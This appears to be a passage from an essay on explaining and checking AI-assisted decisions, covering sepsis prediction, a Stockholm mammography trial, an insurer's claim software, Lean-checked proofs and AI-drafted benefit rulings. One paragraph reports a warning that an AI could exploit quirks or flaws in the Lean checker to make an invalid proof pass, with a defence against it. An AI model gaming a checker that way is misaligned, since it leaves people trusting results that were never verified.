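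Suppose the model wrongly gives a patient a 2% chance of sepsis. Because this is a confident prediction, the tool recommends no tests, and the doctor may never see the result that would have changed her mind. If the family later asks why nobody measured the lactate, the explanation may be that the tool didn't suggest it.

A doctor can order the test anyway, and Buijsman notes that his argument assumes clinicians will still know which tests a patient needs. When Zhang and colleagues showed the prototype to the same six clinicians, one responded to its requests with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". A prototype trial with six people can't show whether doctors would lose this skill, but doctors could easily lose it if they all responded that way.

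### A second reader for mammograms

In the screening trial reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, each without seeing the others' results. If either a radiologist or the AI flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Buijsman's account omits this discussion and says that a flag led directly to more tests. During the discussion, the radiologists could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area, so the recall decision, unlike the first readings, was not independent of the AI.

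Because all three read every scan, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found:

| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

By these figures, the AI flagged 1,898 scans that neither radiologist had found suspicious. After the discussions, radiologists recalled only 87 of these women (4.6%), and 19 of them (22%) had cancer. When at least one radiologist had flagged the scan, they recalled 40% of the women, and 15% of those had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were more willing to dismiss a flag if they knew that two colleagues had found nothing. The other 1,811 women didn't have biopsies, so the trial couldn't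 show how many of them had cancer.

Doctors can fully explain a woman's cancer diagnosis in this trial without mentioning the AI, because a pathologist found cancer in her biopsy. Her recall is harder to explain if only the AI flagged her scan. The radiologists can describe what they saw when they looked again, but they might have seen very little and recalled her because they couldn't rule out that the flag was correct.

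The decision would be hardest to explain to a woman who got a false all-clear. Eight of the 269 cancers were found only because of the second radiologist. If AI had replaced that radiologist, the hospital could have told these eight women only that one radiologist and a well-tested program had found nothing. That answer justifies relying on the program, but the arrangement was supposed to make such a justification unnecessary.

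### An insurer whose software can't refuse

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation pays for the treatment of injuries, regardless of who was at fault. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to let software approve the simple ones. One model, built with 12 million past claims, would estimate the probability that a claim should be accepted, and another would estimate how complex it was. The software could not refuse claims, but it would approve those that were likely enough to succeed or simple enough, and pass the rest to staff.

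Buijsman likes this arrangement because anyone whose claim is refused can hear the reasons from an employee who examined it without AI. People whose claims are approved have nothing to contest, so he thinks the software's reliability is enough to justify approvals.

This is the cleanest of his examples, but the software still determines whose claims staff examine. Suppose it approves 90% of claims, and staff refuse the same 80,000 a year as before. They now see only 200,000 claims and refuse 40% of them. Staff will soon learn that the claims they see are often bad, and may read them more suspiciously. According to Buijsman, the company presents these claims to staff as complicated cases that need human attention, which probably makes this less likely.

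The software can also expose people to unequal scrutiny. Suppose two claims have the same small gap in the medical evidence. The software pays one immediately and sends the other to an employee, who notices the gap and refuses the claim. Her reason is sound and she reached it herself. But the claimant would have been paid if the software had not selected his claim, and she can't tell him why it did. If the software selects people from one region more often, every refusal letter will still look sound. The insurer could check for this by adding a random sample of claims to those sent to staff, without telling them which are random. If the random claims from that region are refused no more often than other random claims, but people there are refused much more often overall, the software's selection is probably responsible.

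### Checking the output itself

The strongest version of this approach is to check the AI's output directly. If a model gives 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, you can check it by multiplying, without knowing how the model found the factors. According to Fok and Weld's theory, explanations also help most in such cases.

People can check an AI's mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the six papers run to about 465 pages. OpenAI also published a proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to IT之家, OpenAI did not run the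 check while adding the files to its public collection, but anyone can run it, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) made the same point about an earlier result. If the proof passes, you can accept that the conjecture is false even if you can't follow the proof.

You do have to trust the proof checker. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI could exploit quirks in Lean, or even a real flaw in its logic, to make an invalid proof look valid. Such exploits had been rare. One protection is to write the exact statement in advance, leave the proof blank, and have a separate tool confirm that the AI proved that statement and used no forbidden assumptions. Trusting a checker is still much easier than trusting a neural network, because experts can read the checker's code and everyone uses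 the same checker.

You also have to trust that the formal statement means what you intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its software requires two signatures for every payment over £1,000, but someone mistypes the rule so that it covers payments "over £1,000 and under £100". The checker will accept a proof immediately, because no payment meets both conditions.

Mistakes like this happen in real mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Skrivan (2026) thought one formal version of it was wrong because it defined a solution's duration as an ordinary number and then required that duration to be infinite. No ordinary number is infinite, so anyone could "prove" that no such solutions exist without learning anything about fluids. Noticing this takes an expert, but the expert only has to read the statement and its definitions,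 not hundreds of pages of proof.

### The proof on paper and the proof in Lean

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the version written for people is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{whenever }x\ge -1$$

The faulty proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. The model, when asked to write this argument in Lean, used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is now certain, but the original argument is still wrong, and its author might think that Lean had confirmed it.

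Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, the paper uses four extra derivatives to control a certain function and the Lean version uses five, so Lean has confirmed a weaker estimate than the paper's. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. According to IT之家, the Lean proof in the four-dimensional case also takes a different route from the papers, and it covers only the central claim.

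None of this matters if you only want to know whether the conjecture is true. But a mathematician who wants to understand why it is false, or to use an intermediate result from one of the papers, has to rely on text that Lean hasn't checked.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Most outputs are much harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics. When the Hindustan Times reported on it, OpenAI had not yet released the proof because a committee of five physicists first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

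For everyday work, a simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a task takes a person $D$ minutes, checking the AI's version takes $C$ minutes, and a share $p$ of the AI's versions are wrong and have to be redone by hand. Using the AI saves time on average if

$$C+pD<D,\quad\text{that is, if } C<(1-p)D$$

If a letter takes an hour to write and one AI draft in five is unusable, using the AI saves time only if checking a draft takes less than 48 minutes. Checking a quotation or a sum takes far less.

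Checking that an AI's output leaves nothing out usually takes longer than checking what it includes. If an AI summarises 700 pages of evidence, you can quickly confirm that each sentence has support in the file. To confirm that the summary left out nothing important, you would have to read all 700 pages. Similarly, a radiologist can check one mark on a scan in a few seconds, but she has to read the whole scan to check an all-clear. Busy people will be tempted to check only what the output includes and treat that as a full check.

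### Two drafts and a judge who doesn't know who wrote them

In Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), Henrik Palmer Olsen and two co-authors share the view that a public authority owes people only a legal explanation of its decision. They adapt Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In their *administrative Turing test*, a caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official reads both drafts without knowing which one the AI wrote, finalises the more convincing one and signs it. The AI system then learns from the final decisions.

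If Parent A challenges a refusal written this way, the official can defend it better than someone who approved a single draft, because she has seen how else the case could have gone. The test also leaves a record of the drafts, so comparing them will show if the AI drafts refusals for parents in one part of town while caseworkers draft approvals for the same files.

However, the more convincing draft isn't always the more accurate one. Hiding who wrote each draft also prevents the official from using what she knows about the writers, for instance that the AI does badly with rare illnesses. And the test saves no time if caseworkers still draft every decision. The test would make more sense as a regular check on a random sample of cases.

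Olsen and his co-authors suggest the test only for routine written decisions that resemble many earlier ones. They concede that applicants may not trust a letter from a machine, even if a person would have written the same words. They also concede that using today's human letters as the standard could stop authorities from giving fuller reasons. The second problem is more serious, because an AI system that had learned to write letters as vague as today's would pass the test.

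### Reasons that nobody reasoned through

Nevada planned to have a Google AI system draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, using hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. The state expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, worries that referees will simply sign whatever plausible reasons the system supplies.

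Suppose a woman says she left her job because her manager threatened her, and a referee signs a ruling that her evidence is unconvincing. If he weighed the evidence himself, he can tell her which part seemed doubtful when she asks why, and he might change his mind when he hears her answer. If he only signed the ruling, he can do little more than read it to her. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that a court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so it may not be able to help her either.

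Pasquale argues that officials can't delegate their duty to think about a case. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider submissions about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he could get help finding out what the submissions said, but had to apply his own mind to them. American law emphasizes explaining a decision more than considering the case, so AI-written reasons fit it more easily.

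Pasquale also objects that a language model merely predicts the next word and does not feel what a refusal would mean to someone. This objection is less persuasive, because models that can settle famous conjectures can also produce good arguments, and some human officials show little sympathy too.

The objection holds even if AI reasons well. A valid proof is equally good whoever wrote it, and a false theorem has no valid proof. But in a close case like Parent A's, there may be respectable reasons for either answer, so good reasons are poor evidence that anyone weighed the alternatives. Nevada could require referees to write down their decision and main reason before they see the draft. This would lose much of the time saved, because they would have to read the evidence first. Pasquale would not demand this much for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as fining a driver whom a camera filmed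 passing a red light.

### What the approach gives up

Buijsman's proposal counts against many of the most common uses of AI. It gives a judge reason not to use reoffending scores, and Herbert reason not to use the shortlist that left April out. It also counts against letting agents work unsupervised, except on decisions that nobody would want to contest, like the insurer's approvals.

The approach has the fewest drawbacks where someone can confirm the AI's suggestion independently, as with a blood test or a biopsy. No such test can show whether a loan applicant will repay. If a bank lets its model approve loans but has an officer decide the remaining cases without seeing the model's score, the officer can explain every refusal. But if the model predicts repayment better than the officer does, the bank will make more mistakes about these applicants than if it had let the model decide.

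In Stockholm, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce overall accuracy. The remaining radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings but add about 1,560 discussions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study of Google's software, simulated replacing the second reader and found that reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%.

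Keeping the remaining radiologist is what costs something. Compared with AI alone, one radiologist and AI found 15 more cancers but recalled 680 more women who didn't have cancer. If catching a cancer is worth 20 needless recalls, as in the earlier invented example, those 15 cancers are worth only 300 of them, and the radiologist's reading did more harm than good. It was worthwhile only if a cancer is worth more than about 45 needless recalls. (The comparison is rough, because the radiologists who discussed the AI's flags also knew what their colleagues had seen.)

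Dembrower and colleagues point out that with AI alone, no doctor would look at most of the scans, which raises questions beyond accuracy about medical responsibility and public acceptance. In its announcement, Karolinska Institutet (2023) says the hospital has used one radiologist with AI since June 2023, and predicts that AI could eventually take over most screening assessments.
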